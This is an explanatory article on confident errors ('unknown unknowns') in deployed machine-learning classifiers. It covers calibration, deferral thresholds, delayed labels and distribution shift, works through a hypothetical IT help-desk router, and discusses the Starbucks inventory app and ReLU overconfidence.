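# Unknown unknowns in deployed AI systems: confident wrong answers after the world has changed

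## Deployed models, confidence scores and change

In machine learning, an unknown unknown is a wrong answer that a model gives with high confidence, so nothing in its output indicates a need for review. Such errors have several causes, including the passage of time. An organisation trains a model on past cases and keeps using it while products, teams, customers and rules change. The model continues to give answers based on those past cases, often with the same confidence as before.

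Few organisations have an established way of noticing this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It notes that most testing happens before release, in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use, and lists detecting drift (a growing mismatch between a model and its surroundings) as an unsolved problem. In a 2025 survey by the firm Pacific.ai, cited in TechTarget's *How leaders can spot AI drift before it hurts the business*, only 48% of organisations reported monitoring their live systems for accuracy, drift and misuse.

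### From an input to a confidence score

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of answers, called classes. A spam filter has two classes. An IT help desk's router has one for each team that might handle a ticket, sometimes hundreds. Mandal, Malhotra and colleagues at IBM (2018) described such a router in *Cognitive system to achieve human-level accuracy in automated assignment*. Three service providers used it on more than 40,000 emails a month. Its largest training set held 712,320 past emails and 428 teams. Each email had a label, the correct answer for that case, which here meant the team that had handled it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels as often as possible, after which the parameters stay fixed.

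Given a new ticket, a neural classifier first computes one raw number per class. A function called softmax turns these into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

$$\text{score}_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw number for class $k$, and the sum runs over every class on the list. Suppose a router chooses among three teams and computes 5 for Network, 2 for Hardware and 0 for Payroll. Softmax gives 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. The router's answer is Network, and its confidence score is the highest of the three values, 0.947. People usually read this score as the model's estimated chance of being right.

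The scores must add up to 1, so all the probability goes to classes on the list, whatever the input. Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles*, an interactive demonstration from 2023, lets visitors feed pictures of other objects to a classifier trained on handwritten digits. The classifier can only choose among the ten digits, so it labels a shoe as one of them, and the score can be very high.

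Other classifiers produce their confidence scores differently. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, compared several on a public set of 47,837 IT tickets. For a random forest, a model made up of many small decision trees, the confidence was the share of trees that voted for the winning class. For large language models, it was a number the model wrote next to its answer when prompted for one. All these scores lie between 0 and 1, but none can be assumed to be a probability without a separate check.

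### Calibration

That check concerns calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers that a calibrated model gives at 0.9, about 90% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the right one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence score. Calibration belongs to groups of answers. A single ticket goes to the right team or the wrong one, and neither outcome can show that 0.95 was the proper number for it. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. The result is the expected calibration error. Owing to the weighting, a wide gap among a small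 number of answers hardly moves it.

Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier's average confidence was well above its accuracy, while a much older 5-layer network's confidence closely matched its accuracy. Not every large network is overconfident, though. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some later families are both highly accurate and well calibrated. Engineers can also correct the scores after training by setting aside cases with known labels, measuring how often the model is right at each level of confidence, and replacing the raw score with that rate. In Gupta's tests, a correction of this kind cut the calibration error of eight language-model set-ups from between 0.33 and 0.59 to below 0.05.

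Even so, a corrected score may be of little use. One of the eight set-ups used GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, which gave every ticket a confidence of 1.000 and was right on 46% of them. After the correction, every ticket scored 0.480, which is about right on average but cannot separate good answers from bad ones. A more important limitation here is that the method assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the training cases, the cases set aside and the later test cases all come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of inputs and right answers. A calibration check carried out in March may therefore not hold for later tickets if that mix has changed.

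### Thresholds and deferral

To act on confidence scores, an organisation picks a threshold. Answers that score at or above it take effect without human review, and the rest go to a person, which is known as deferral. Gupta traces the idea to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between making errors and refusing to answer. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) traces its development to models that learn during training when to defer.

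One way to choose the threshold is to compare the cost of a wrong routing with the cost of human review. Gupta supposes, for illustration, that a correct automatic routing costs nothing, human review costs 1 unit and a wrong routing costs 5. If a ticket has probability $p$ of going to the right team, sending it automatically costs $5(1-p)$ on average, which is no more than the cost of human review when $p$ is at least 0.80. *ComplianceGate* (2026), a design for regulated industries, also uses 80% as its default and sends queries below that confidence to the most restricted class of system. Mandal and colleagues instead found from audit logs that human dispatchers chose the right team about 85% of the time, and set the threshold so that they could expect the router to do at least as well.

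A higher confidence threshold makes automatic decisions more accurate but leaves more work for people. Gupta's simplest classifier sent 84.7% of tickets to the right team when it routed all of them. At a threshold of 0.60, it routed 70.5% of tickets automatically, 95.0% of them correctly; at 0.80, it routed 48.7%, 98.2% of them correctly. Of the thresholds he tried, 0.60 gave the lowest total cost under his cost figures, although the theoretical best threshold was 0.80. A lower threshold was probably safe because the classifier's confidence scores were lower than its actual accuracy. It was right on about 85% of tickets with confidence between 0.60 and 0.70, calculated from his figures. The error rate at a given threshold therefore depends on calibration, and if the relation between score and accuracy changes, the same threshold lets through a different share of errors.

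### Late labels and fixed models

Detecting such a movement requires labels, which are scarce after deployment. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, points out that card fraud comes to light only days or weeks after a payment, when customers report charges they did not make. In clinical prediction, labels can take years to arrive. He calls the interval between decision and label a blind period. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) uses mental-health data to simulate how this delay affects an alarm set to sound when precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) falls more than 5% below its starting level. The alarm sounded soon after the decline began when labels were instant, but with delays of months to years, which are realistic for such outcomes, it did not sound before the simulation ended.

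Some labels never arrive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives an example in which feedback depends on the decision itself: a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. In other settings, the review budget covers only a fraction of cases. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that in medicine, the system's recommendation may also alter the treatment, and with it the outcome that was to serve as the label. In work described in the same review, Coombs and colleagues compared an imaging system's predictions with diagnoses that a language model had extracted from radiology reports, though these substitute labels can also be wrong.

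A help desk can find out the right answer more easily than a hospital, because most tickets close within a reasonable time and the team that closed a ticket is a fair guide to where it should have gone. A person routinely reviews each deferred ticket and so labels it almost at once. A ticket above the confidence threshold goes through without this review, and its label depends on what the receiving team does with it. The desk therefore learns soonest about the tickets its router was least confident about.

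Deployed classifiers usually do not learn from new cases until somebody retrains them. ServiceNow, whose software runs many corporate help desks, offers retraining at intervals from 30 to 180 days, but the default is to train once, according to its developer reference page *ClassificationSolution*. Even frequent retraining does not remove the lag. ServiceNow's *Predictive Intelligence* suggests, for example, training on incidents closed within the last six months. A model retrained this way one month after a reorganisation would draw about five-sixths of its examples from before the reorganisation. In finance, according to Solozobov, internal validation rules delay a new model further.

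### Kinds of change

A distribution shift is any difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it encounters in use. If $X$ is the input and $Y$ is the right answer, their joint distribution is $P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X)$, where $P(X)$ describes how common each input is and $P(Y \mid X)$ describes the right answer for a given input. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, classifies shifts by which of these factors changes. In practice, the list of classes and the supply of data can also change.

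Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, while the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, when a firm opens an office in Lisbon, a ticket router trained on English tickets starts to receive Portuguese ones, but tickets about broken printers should still go to the Hardware team.

A new category is a correct answer that is missing from the model's list of possible answers. Mandal and colleagues encountered new categories regularly because client companies renamed, split and merged their teams, mostly at short notice. The trained models could not assign tickets to the newly formed teams, and IBM added hand-written rules that could override the classifier.

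In label shift, the frequency of each class, $P(Y)$, changes while the cases within each class look the same as before. For example, after a long public holiday, more people have forgotten their passwords, but they describe the problem in the usual words.

Concept drift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, meaning that the right answer for a given input has changed. TechTarget gives the example of fraud detection, where a pattern of purchases that once suggested a stolen card may now come from an honest customer whose habits have changed because of inflation or travel.

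The data feed can also change while the world stays the same. A redesigned web form may stop passing on the "location" field, or a sensor may switch from Fahrenheit to Celsius. *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) mentions a similar case, changes in the number of attributes, and treats it as a shift in the inputs.

Researchers define the types of shift differently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) classes a new category as concept shift, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) classes it as label shift. Only some definitions of concept drift require the inputs to stay the same. The wider definitions, which let the inputs change too, suit deployed systems better, because a product launch or a reorganisation seldom changes only one thing.

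### A help desk before and after a launch

In this hypothetical example, a help desk's router receives 1,000 tickets a day and has a confidence threshold of 0.80. It sends 900 tickets to teams automatically and defers the other 100 to a person. Of the 900, 97% go to the right team and the other 27 are errors.

In 40 of the 900 daily tickets, an employee writes some version of "cannot sign in". The usual cause is a connection fault, and 38 of the 40 belong to the Network team. The router sends all 40 to that team with a confidence of 0.95. Since 38 out of 40 is 95%, the router is perfectly calibrated on these tickets.

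Then the company launches a new sign-in service and sets up an Identity team to look after it. The service produces 15 extra tickets a day that use the same words as the old ones, and all 15 belong to Identity. Nobody has retrained the router, so Identity is not on its list of teams. It sends these tickets to Network too, again with a confidence score of 0.95.

| Per day | Before the launch | After the launch |
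|---|---|---|
| Tickets received | 1,000 | 1,015 |
| Deferred to a person | 100 | 100 |
| Sent automatically | 900 | 915 |
| Errors among those sent automatically | 27 | 42 |
| Accuracy of automatic routing | 97.0% | 95.4% |
| "Cannot sign in" tickets | 40 | 55 |
| Of these, tickets that belong to Network | 38 (95%) | 38 (69%) |
| Router's confidence on these tickets | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The launch combines several kinds of change. Identity is a new category, and sign-in trouble has become more frequent. There is also concept drift, because the chance that a ticket with these words belongs to Network has dropped from 95% to 69%, even though the text of the tickets has not changed.

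Overall accuracy falls by 1.6 percentage points, which a manager could easily mistake for an ordinary bad week. Errors on sign-in tickets rise from 2 a day to 17. A router calibrated to the new situation would give these tickets a confidence of 0.69, below the 0.80 threshold, so all 55 would go to a person. Because the deployed router gives them 0.95 instead, it sends none of them to a person.

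## What separates an unknown unknown from a known unknown

The help desk's router now sends 17 sign-in tickets a day to the wrong team with a confidence of 0.95. Under the usual definition in machine learning, all 17 are unknown unknowns. If the router had scored them at 0.60, they would have been known unknowns, and a person would have checked each ticket before routing it. The distinction therefore depends on the score and the threshold as well as on the error. Outside machine learning, the two phrases have an older meaning that doesn't involve scores, and researchers sometimes switch between the two meanings.

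### From weapons procurement to machine learning

American defence officials and contractors were already using both phrases in the late 1960s. Acquisition Talk's *You can't place a price on an unknown* (2021) reproduces a passage with an argument that cost estimates for new weapons deserve little trust when development may take ten years. According to the passage, engineers can use their experience to plan for some unknowns, but others always come as a surprise, and people in the trade called these "unk-unks". Risk managers still use the phrases in much the same way. A cancelled flight is a known unknown to a traveller, who cannot tell whether it will happen but can allow a spare day.

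Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrases famous at a press briefing in February 2002, when a journalist asked about reports of no direct link between Saddam Hussein and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, he explains known unknowns as gaps in our knowledge that we know exist, and unknown unknowns as gaps that we do not know exist. He had heard a version of the phrase in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, while they served together on a commission on ballistic missiles. Its members worried that some intelligence briefers who had no information about a possible activity concluded that it was not taking place. A help-desk manager would make a similar mistake by concluding from an empty review queue that the router had made no errors.

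*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) opens with Rumsfeld's words and applies the phrase "unknown unknowns" to predictive models. It describes a firm whose model scores web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can avoid pages that contain it. Less than 0.1% of web pages do, and when the model classifies one of them as harmless, the firm usually never finds out. The standard way to look for a model's errors was to have people label the cases on which it was least certain. *Beat the Machine* calls those cases known unknowns and objects that this search avoids exactly the cases in which a model is confident and wrong. The researchers paid people to look for such cases instead.

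### A wrong answer above or below the threshold

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, gave a definition that later researchers took up. A known unknown is a case on which the model has low confidence and errs. An unknown unknown is a case on which it is highly confident and wrong. If $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the right one, $\hat{P}$ the confidence score and $t$ the threshold, then

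$$\text{known unknown:}\quad \hat{Y} \neq Y \ \text{ and } \ \hat{P} < t$$

$$\text{unknown unknown:}\quad \hat{Y} \neq Y \ \text{ and } \ \hat{P} \geq t$$

One example is a classifier that tells cats from dogs. All the dogs in its training pictures are black, and all the cats are white or brown. Colour alone separates the two classes, so the classifier may learn to rely on colour and ignore noses and whiskers. When it later receives a picture of a white dog, it answers "cat" with high confidence.

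The definition leaves the threshold to the system's designer. Maurer and Bennette report in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* that research on two-class classifiers typically sets it at 0.65. A wrong answer given with 0.70 confidence would be an unknown unknown in those studies but a known unknown at the help desk, where the threshold is 0.80. The designer also picks what Lakkaraju and colleagues call a critical class, an answer that does serious harm when wrong, and the search covers only confident answers of that class. The search would include the 15 Identity tickets if the help desk chose Network as its critical class, but not if it chose Payroll.

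Lakkaraju and colleagues count only low-confidence answers that turn out to be wrong as known unknowns, while Attenberg and colleagues use the term for any case on which the model is uncertain. The wider definition suits a help desk better, because the desk has to defer a ticket before anyone knows whether the router's answer was right. By that definition, all 100 tickets the desk defers each day are known unknowns, including those the router would have sent to the right team.

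The desk can count and read the tickets it defers, but its unknown unknowns are not set aside for review in this way. After the launch, it routes 915 tickets a day automatically and sends 42 of them to the wrong team. At the moment of routing, nothing distinguishes those 42 from the other 873.

But some of these errors have something in common. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that unknown unknowns caused by gaps in the training data come in clusters of similar cases, as the white dogs do, and Attenberg and colleagues found signs of such clusters in the errors that people submitted to them. A blind spot is a cluster of similar cases on which a model is wrong far more often than its confidence implies. At the help desk, 17 of the 42 misrouted tickets contain some version of "cannot sign in".

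### Confident errors and unforeseen possibilities

Rumsfeld used "unknown unknowns" for things people had not thought of, while Lakkaraju and colleagues define them by the confidence a model assigns to a wrong answer. *Beat the Machine* contains both ideas. It separates small mistakes from big ones by the model's confidence, but it also raises the possibility of a kind of hate speech that the model's builders "did not consider". The real cases it mentions include expressions of hatred toward dwarves and toward data miners.

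People's failure to foresee a case and a model's confident error on it often go together, but either can occur without the other. If nobody thinks of white dogs, nobody puts any into the training set, and the classifier then mistakes them for cats. In the help-desk example, managers foresaw that employees would have trouble with the new sign-in service and set up a team to look after it. The 15 tickets a day are still unknown unknowns for the router, because nobody updated it for the new service. Employees might also report a fault that nobody at the company had imagined, in wording absent from the router's training data. If the router scores those tickets at 0.45, they go to a person under the desk's ordinary procedure.

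How an organisation can reduce its unknown unknowns depends on which of the two it means. Staff in a planning meeting can think of more things that might happen, but they cannot find out there how the router will score the resulting tickets. Running sample tickets through the router shows the scores, but only if someone has thought of the right samples.

The two senses also differ once somebody notices the error. For Rumsfeld, a gap that people have discovered is no longer an unknown unknown. i2Insights' *Looking in the right places to identify “unknown unknowns” in projects* (2019), an article on project management, likewise describes tools for converting unknown unknowns into known ones. Under the definition based on confidence, discovery alone doesn't change an error's status. After the desk's manager learns that sign-in tickets are being misrouted, the router will still send them to Network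 at 0.95, and they remain unknown unknowns until the desk changes the model, its scores or the rule for acting on those scores.

A third use of the phrase concerns the training data. Zhang, Zhao and Zhou (2020), in *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns*, consider a community health centre that has no CT scanner. Some of its patients with a cough and shortness of breath have lung cancer, but without a scan the doctors diagnose asthma or pneumonia. A model trained on the centre's records has no class for lung cancer, and nothing in the records shows that one is missing, because every cancer patient is labelled with another disease. Similarly, if Network staff fix and close some of the help desk's Identity tickets themselves, the next training set will include Identity cases labelled Network.

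Zhang and colleagues look for a hidden class among the cases on which the model has low confidence, and they assume that its high-confidence answers are safe. Lakkaraju and colleagues do nearly the reverse. Zhang and colleagues defend their approach on practical grounds. Lakkaraju's method relies on an oracle, someone who can supply the right answer for any case on request, but in the clinic even an expert could not name the right disease from the records alone. Checking the confident diagnoses would therefore achieve little without new information such as a scan. Assuming those diagnoses are safe is a reasonable way to make the problem manageable, but it leaves out the confident errors that Lakkaraju and colleagues set out to find. A reader who meets the phrase "unknown unknowns" in a paper has to check which problem the paper addresses.

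### Unfamiliar inputs, attacks, hallucinations and uncertainty

An unfamiliar input is one unlike anything in the training data, such as the shoe shown to a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier may be confident about the shoe, which makes its answer an unknown unknown, but it may also give a low score. A model can also happen to be right about an unfamiliar input. For example, a router trained on English could recognise a product name in a Portuguese ticket and send it to the correct team. An unknown unknown can also come from a familiar input. The Identity tickets use the same words as tickets that the router has handled correctly for years, so software that looks for strange text would not flag any of them.

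An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model fail, often by changes too small for a person to notice. If the model is confident in its wrong answer, the result is also an unknown unknown, but most unknown unknowns involve no attacker. Android Police's *Machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet* (2021) describes a contest in which Google asked people to search an existing collection for real photographs that models would confidently get wrong. Some candidates were rare, such as an obscure breed of dog. Others were tricky because of an odd angle or framing, although a person could tell from the context what they showed. A photograph of a racing car, seen from an unusual angle through shimmering heat, was both rare and tricky.

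"Hallucination" usually means a statement by a generative model that has no basis in fact or in its sources. The term describes the content of an answer, whereas "unknown unknown" describes an error together with its score. If a system gives an invented statement a low score and holds it for review, the statement is a known unknown. A router that picks from a fixed list of teams does not invent anything, and its answer for sign-in tickets was correct until the launch. Journalists use "hallucination" more loosely. Maruccia, in *Starbucks tried using AI to count syrup bottles*, applies it to an app that overlooked bottles on a shelf. Language models can also make ordinary confident errors when used as classifiers, and *Illuminating Blind Spots* describes small models as especially prone to them.

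Researchers also distinguish reducible (epistemic) uncertainty, which more data could remove, from irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty, which would remain however much data they had. The sign-in tickets involve both. Of the 55 that now arrive each day, 38 belong to Network, but all 55 have the same text, so no model that reads only the text can tell which 38. The best any router can do from the text alone is give Network a 69% chance, and more tickets of the same kind would not improve on that. The gap between 69% and the router's score of 0.95 is reducible, because a few weeks of new labels would close it.

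Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on the model's inputs. If the ticket form recorded which sign-in service the employee had tried to use, a retrained router could separate most Identity tickets from Network tickets. In the clinic, the CT scan similarly provides the missing information. Unknown unknowns can arise from either kind of uncertainty. Even a perfectly calibrated router sends some tickets to the wrong team, because identically worded tickets can have different causes.

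### Expected errors and excess errors

By the definition above, the 2 sign-in tickets a day that the router misrouted before the launch were also unknown unknowns. But the router was perfectly calibrated on sign-in tickets, so its score of 0.95 already implied that number of mistakes.

Maurer and Bennette regard this as a flaw in the definition. Even a perfectly calibrated model produces unknown unknowns, because a share $1-p$ of its answers at confidence $p$ will be wrong. A search that is rewarded for finding each of them "may reveal nothing more than a correct assessment of predictive certainty". A sensible user expects the errors that the model's confidence scores imply and plans for them, but cannot plan for a model that is wrong more often than that. Maurer and Bennette propose to look for those cases, which they call overconfident unknown unknowns.

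To measure the excess, they borrow from medical statistics, where researchers compare the deaths in a group of patients with the number that the patients' initial risk would predict. Their standardized discovery ratio does the same for errors:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{errors found}}{\sum_i (1 - \hat{P}_i)}$$

The sum over all checked answers is the number of errors that the scores predict. For the sign-in tickets before the launch, the scores predict 40 × 0.05 = 2 errors and the router makes 2, a ratio of 1. After the launch, the scores predict 55 × 0.05 = 2.75 errors and the router makes 17, a ratio of about 6.2.

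The ratio of actual to predicted errors depends on which tickets are counted. Suppose the router was calibrated across all 900 automatic tickets before the launch, so its scores correctly predicted 27 errors. The 15 new tickets add 15 errors but only 0.75 to the prediction, so the ratio for the whole desk becomes 42 divided by 27.75, or about 1.5. In small groups, the ratio also varies by chance. The example has exactly 2 errors in 40 tickets every day, but at a real desk, a calibrated router with a 5% error rate would make four or more errors in 40 tickets on about one day in seven. The ratio on those days would be 2 or higher even though nothing had changed.

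Counting errors above a threshold can also hide where a model is overconfident. Of the classifiers Maurer and Bennette examined on four data sets, two were most overconfident just above the threshold of 0.65, while a third was most overconfident near 0.9. Maurer and Bennette's ratio needs no threshold, and neither does the payment scheme in *Beat the Machine*, which paid people more the more confident the model had been in its wrong answer.

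Their argument is sound for anyone who wants to know whether a model's scores can be trusted, but the 2 expected errors still do harm. The desk can predict that about 2 sign-in tickets a day will be misrouted, but not which ones, and the employees who wrote them wait as long as the others. Keeping both ideas under separate names is clearer. All 17 misrouted tickets are unknown unknowns, because the term applies to single cases. "Blind spot" applies to groups, and the sign-in tickets became one only after the launch, when their error rate rose from the 5% that the score implies to 31%.

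A desk cannot tell from the score which tickets make up the excess. In the example, we know that the 15 new errors are Identity tickets and the 2 old ones are not. A real desk would see 17 misrouted tickets with the same words and the same score, and it would have to investigate each one to learn which errors the launch had caused.

### Moving the threshold or correcting the score

If the desk raised its threshold from 0.80 to 0.96, the router would defer every sign-in ticket. Its 17 wrong answers would then count as known unknowns, although the model, the tickets and the scores would not have changed. So in this vocabulary, whether an error is known or unknown depends partly on a rule the organisation sets.

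Raising the threshold is still a poor remedy. It also defers every other ticket that scores between 0.80 and 0.96, most of which the router would have sent to the right team. Before the launch, a threshold of 0.96 would have required people to review all 40 sign-in tickets each day, although 38 of them needed no help. The new threshold would also miss the next blind spot if the router scored those tickets at 0.97.

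The alternative is to correct the score, using sign-in tickets from after the launch for which the desk has since learned the right team. The router would then score these tickets at 0.69 and defer all 55 under the original threshold.

| Sign-in tickets per day | Score | Threshold | Sent automatically | Unknown unknowns | Wrong answers deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 0.95 | 0.80 | 40 | 2 | 0 |
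| After the launch | 0.95 | 0.80 | 55 | 17 | 0 |
| After the launch, higher threshold | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| After the launch, corrected score | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

The last two rows have the same effect on sign-in tickets, but the corrected score doesn't affect the rest of the desk's work. It also gives the reviewer better information, since 0.69 is the actual chance that a ticket belongs to Network.

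The correction works only if the desk measures sign-in tickets separately. The usual method groups answers by their score, whatever their subject. Suppose that 200 other tickets a day also score 0.95 and that 190 of them go to the right team. With the sign-in tickets, that makes 255 tickets at this score after the launch, 228 of them routed correctly. The corrected score for all of them would be 0.89, which is still above the threshold, so the router would keep sending every sign-in ticket to Network. The desk would get 0.69 only if someone suspected sign-in tickets in particular, or if the method compared many groups of tickets and flagged this one as unusual.

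### Unknown to whom?

An error can be an unknown unknown for a model even when a person can easily see it. A Network technician who opens one of the Identity tickets will soon realise that the connection is fine. But the router's score stays at 0.95, and the desk's manager won't find out unless the technician reports the mistake. According to i2Insights, investigations of space shuttle disasters, train derailments and terrorist attacks commonly find that somebody on the project knew a crucial fact that never reached the people in charge. An article in Aerospace America uses "unknown knowns" for knowledge that an organisation has but does not recognise.

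Staff at the coffee chain Starbucks could see one system's mistakes for themselves. In September 2025 the company introduced Automated Counting, an app made by a small firm, NomadGo, in its North American stores. Staff scanned the storeroom shelves with a tablet, and the app used the tablet's camera and laser sensor to count milk, syrups and other supplies. According to GeekWire's *Starbucks scrapped an AI inventory tool*, which draws on an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, the app was meant to cut an hour's work to 10 or 12 minutes and reached 11,300 stores.

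The app often miscounted. It confused similar kinds of milk, and reflections in a shiny refrigerator could make it count cartons twice. Anyone at the shelf could check the count against the bottles in front of them, but Starbucks also used the counts to decide what to send to each store. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* that Carl Addison, a shift supervisor in Washington state, said wrong counts could leave a store short of products it needed.

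Reuters had reported frequent miscounts in February 2026, well before Starbucks withdrew the app, according to IBTimes UK's *Starbucks AI Inventory Tool Gets Booted*. *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Starbucks told NomadGo on 3 April that it was dropping the app, and told its own baristas about six weeks later. The company has since said that it listened to feedback when the tool fell short. NomadGo's chief executive, David Greschler, attributed the decision to changes in leadership and strategy. Neither statement gives the date on which head office first learned how often the app was wrong, so it is hard to say how long the stores knew about the errors before head office did.

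It is also unclear whether the miscounts meet the definition based on confidence, because none of these press accounts mentions a confidence score or threshold. If the app gave low scores to doubtful counts and nobody acted on them, the errors were known unknowns that the company handled badly. If it reported a doubled carton count with the same confidence as any other number, the errors were unknown unknowns for the app, even though they were obvious to the barista.

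Changing products may have made the app worse, but they cannot explain its first errors. Engadget's *Starbucks abandons its AI inventory tool after only nine months* notes that Starbucks's own launch video showed the app missing a bottle of peppermint syrup, and GeekWire says that faults appeared in the stores almost immediately. NomadGo's system had reached 99% accuracy in controlled tests. The early failures therefore seem to have come from moving from a test setting to real storerooms, with their reflections and clutter, rather than from anything that changed after September.

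Later changes probably did add errors. Greschler said that seasonal cups and limited-time packaging could require up to six weeks of retraining, and NomadGo's developers sometimes heard about new items only when they were already on the shelves. Starbucks plans its holiday cups in advance, but they could still be new to the app. Addison similarly recalled that the app "started off not particularly accurate and got less accurate over time". But Addison is only one supervisor, and Greschler had a commercial reason to stress the difficulty of changing stock. Separating the two causes would require accuracy figures from the same stores before and after new packaging arrived, which the press accounts don't include.

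## How a change in the world makes confident answers wrong

A router with fixed parameters gives the same ticket the same score every time, so its confidence can change only if the tickets change. At least six kinds of change in the world can make its confident answers wrong. In some, the tickets look exactly as they did before and the router stays just as confident. In others, the tickets look strange, and the router may become either less or more confident.

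### The right answer changes while the input stays the same

The "cannot sign in" tickets are the simplest case. Employees type the same words after the launch as before it, so the router does the same arithmetic and arrives at 0.95 again. Meanwhile, the chance that such a ticket belongs to Network depends on how many Identity tickets arrive with it. If there are $n$ of them a day, then

$$P(\text{Network} \mid \text{these words}) = \frac{38}{40+n}$$

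Suppose the company moves its staff to the new sign-in service in stages. At 7 Identity tickets a day, the chance that a sign-in ticket belongs to Network is 81%. At 8 a day it is 79%, below the desk's 80% threshold, and a router updated for the change would start deferring sign-in tickets. The deployed router would still send them all to Network even if there were 100 Identity tickets a day and only 27% of the total belonged there.

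Neither the text nor the score shows the change. The desk could notice that it now gets 55 of these tickets a day instead of 40, but even that clue would be missing if the company had handed all sign-in faults from Network to Identity without launching anything. The same number of tickets would arrive in the same words, and the router would misroute every one.

### A new category appears

Some of the new team's tickets will use new words. Suppose an employee writes that the authenticator app shows no code. The router has three teams on its list and computes raw numbers of 1 for Network, −2 for Hardware and −4 for Payroll. To apply softmax by hand, raise $e$ to each number and divide by the total:

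$$e^{1} = 2.718, \quad e^{-2} = 0.135, \quad e^{-4} = 0.018, \quad \text{total} = 2.872$$

$$\text{score for Network} = \frac{2.718}{2.872} = 0.947$$

An ordinary Network ticket with raw numbers of 5, 2 and 0 gets the same score. Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw numbers, so subtracting 4 from all three doesn't change the score. Lower numbers may mean that a ticket fits no team well, but softmax discards that information.

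If Identity is added to the list with a raw number of 4 and, for simplicity, the other three raw numbers stay the same, the total becomes 57.47, Identity scores 0.950 and Network drops from 0.947 to 0.047. Network's earlier score was therefore a comparison with Hardware and Payroll only.

A new category doesn't always produce a confident error. If the raw numbers had been 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the highest score would have been 0.40 and a person would have reviewed the ticket. Confident errors are most likely when new cases resemble one old class much more than the others.

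In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this with text. They trained a classifier on ten of the twenty topics in a collection of newsgroup posts, where it reached 95.5% accuracy, and then gave it posts from the other ten. With most of the methods they tried, the classifier was less certain on the unseen topics, spreading its scores more evenly than on the familiar ones. It was less certain still on sentences from an entirely different source. Correcting the scores after training did not noticeably increase its uncertainty on the unseen topics.

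In a harder test, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to name ten kinds of bacteria from DNA sequences. The classifiers were right about 80% of the time. When the test also included sequences from 60 other kinds, fewer than 65% of the answers given at a confidence of 0.9 or more were right, even with the best method. The exact figure depends on how many unseen bacteria are in the mix, since any answer about them counts as an error, but a user who relied on the confidence score would have expected at least 90% to be right.

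### An input lies far from the training data

A large family of neural networks eventually becomes more confident as inputs become less familiar. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

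Because each unit has only these two behaviours, the network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within any one region, every raw number is a linear function of the input, meaning that it changes at a constant rate in any given direction. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never enters it again. Anyone who starts at the origin and keeps going in one direction therefore crosses a limited number of boundaries and then stays in a single region for good. From there on, the raw number for class $k$ is

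$$z_k = \alpha s_k + a_k$$

where $\alpha$ is the factor by which the original input has been multiplied, $s_k$ is the slope for that class in that direction and $a_k$ is a constant. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of the others by an amount that grows with $\alpha$. Softmax turns a growing lead into a score that approaches 1.

Suppose a small ticket router uses only the number of employees a fault affects, and its training tickets involved between 1 and 10 people. For each additional person affected, the raw number rises by 0.5 for Network, by 0.2 for Hardware and not at all for Payroll.

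| Employees affected | Raw numbers (Network, Hardware, Payroll) | Confidence in Network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 2.5, 1, 0 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5, 2, 0 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 10, 4, 0 | 0.997 |

One morning someone files a ticket because 200 people cannot print. The router sends it to Network with a score that rounds to 1.000, but the cause is a broken print server, so the ticket belongs to Hardware. No training ticket involved anywhere near 200 people, so the near-certainty comes entirely from extending a straight line beyond the training data.

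Correcting the scores doesn't solve this. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw numbers by one constant before softmax. With a constant of 2, the router's score would reach 0.95 at 20 employees instead of 10, and would keep rising as the number of employees grew.

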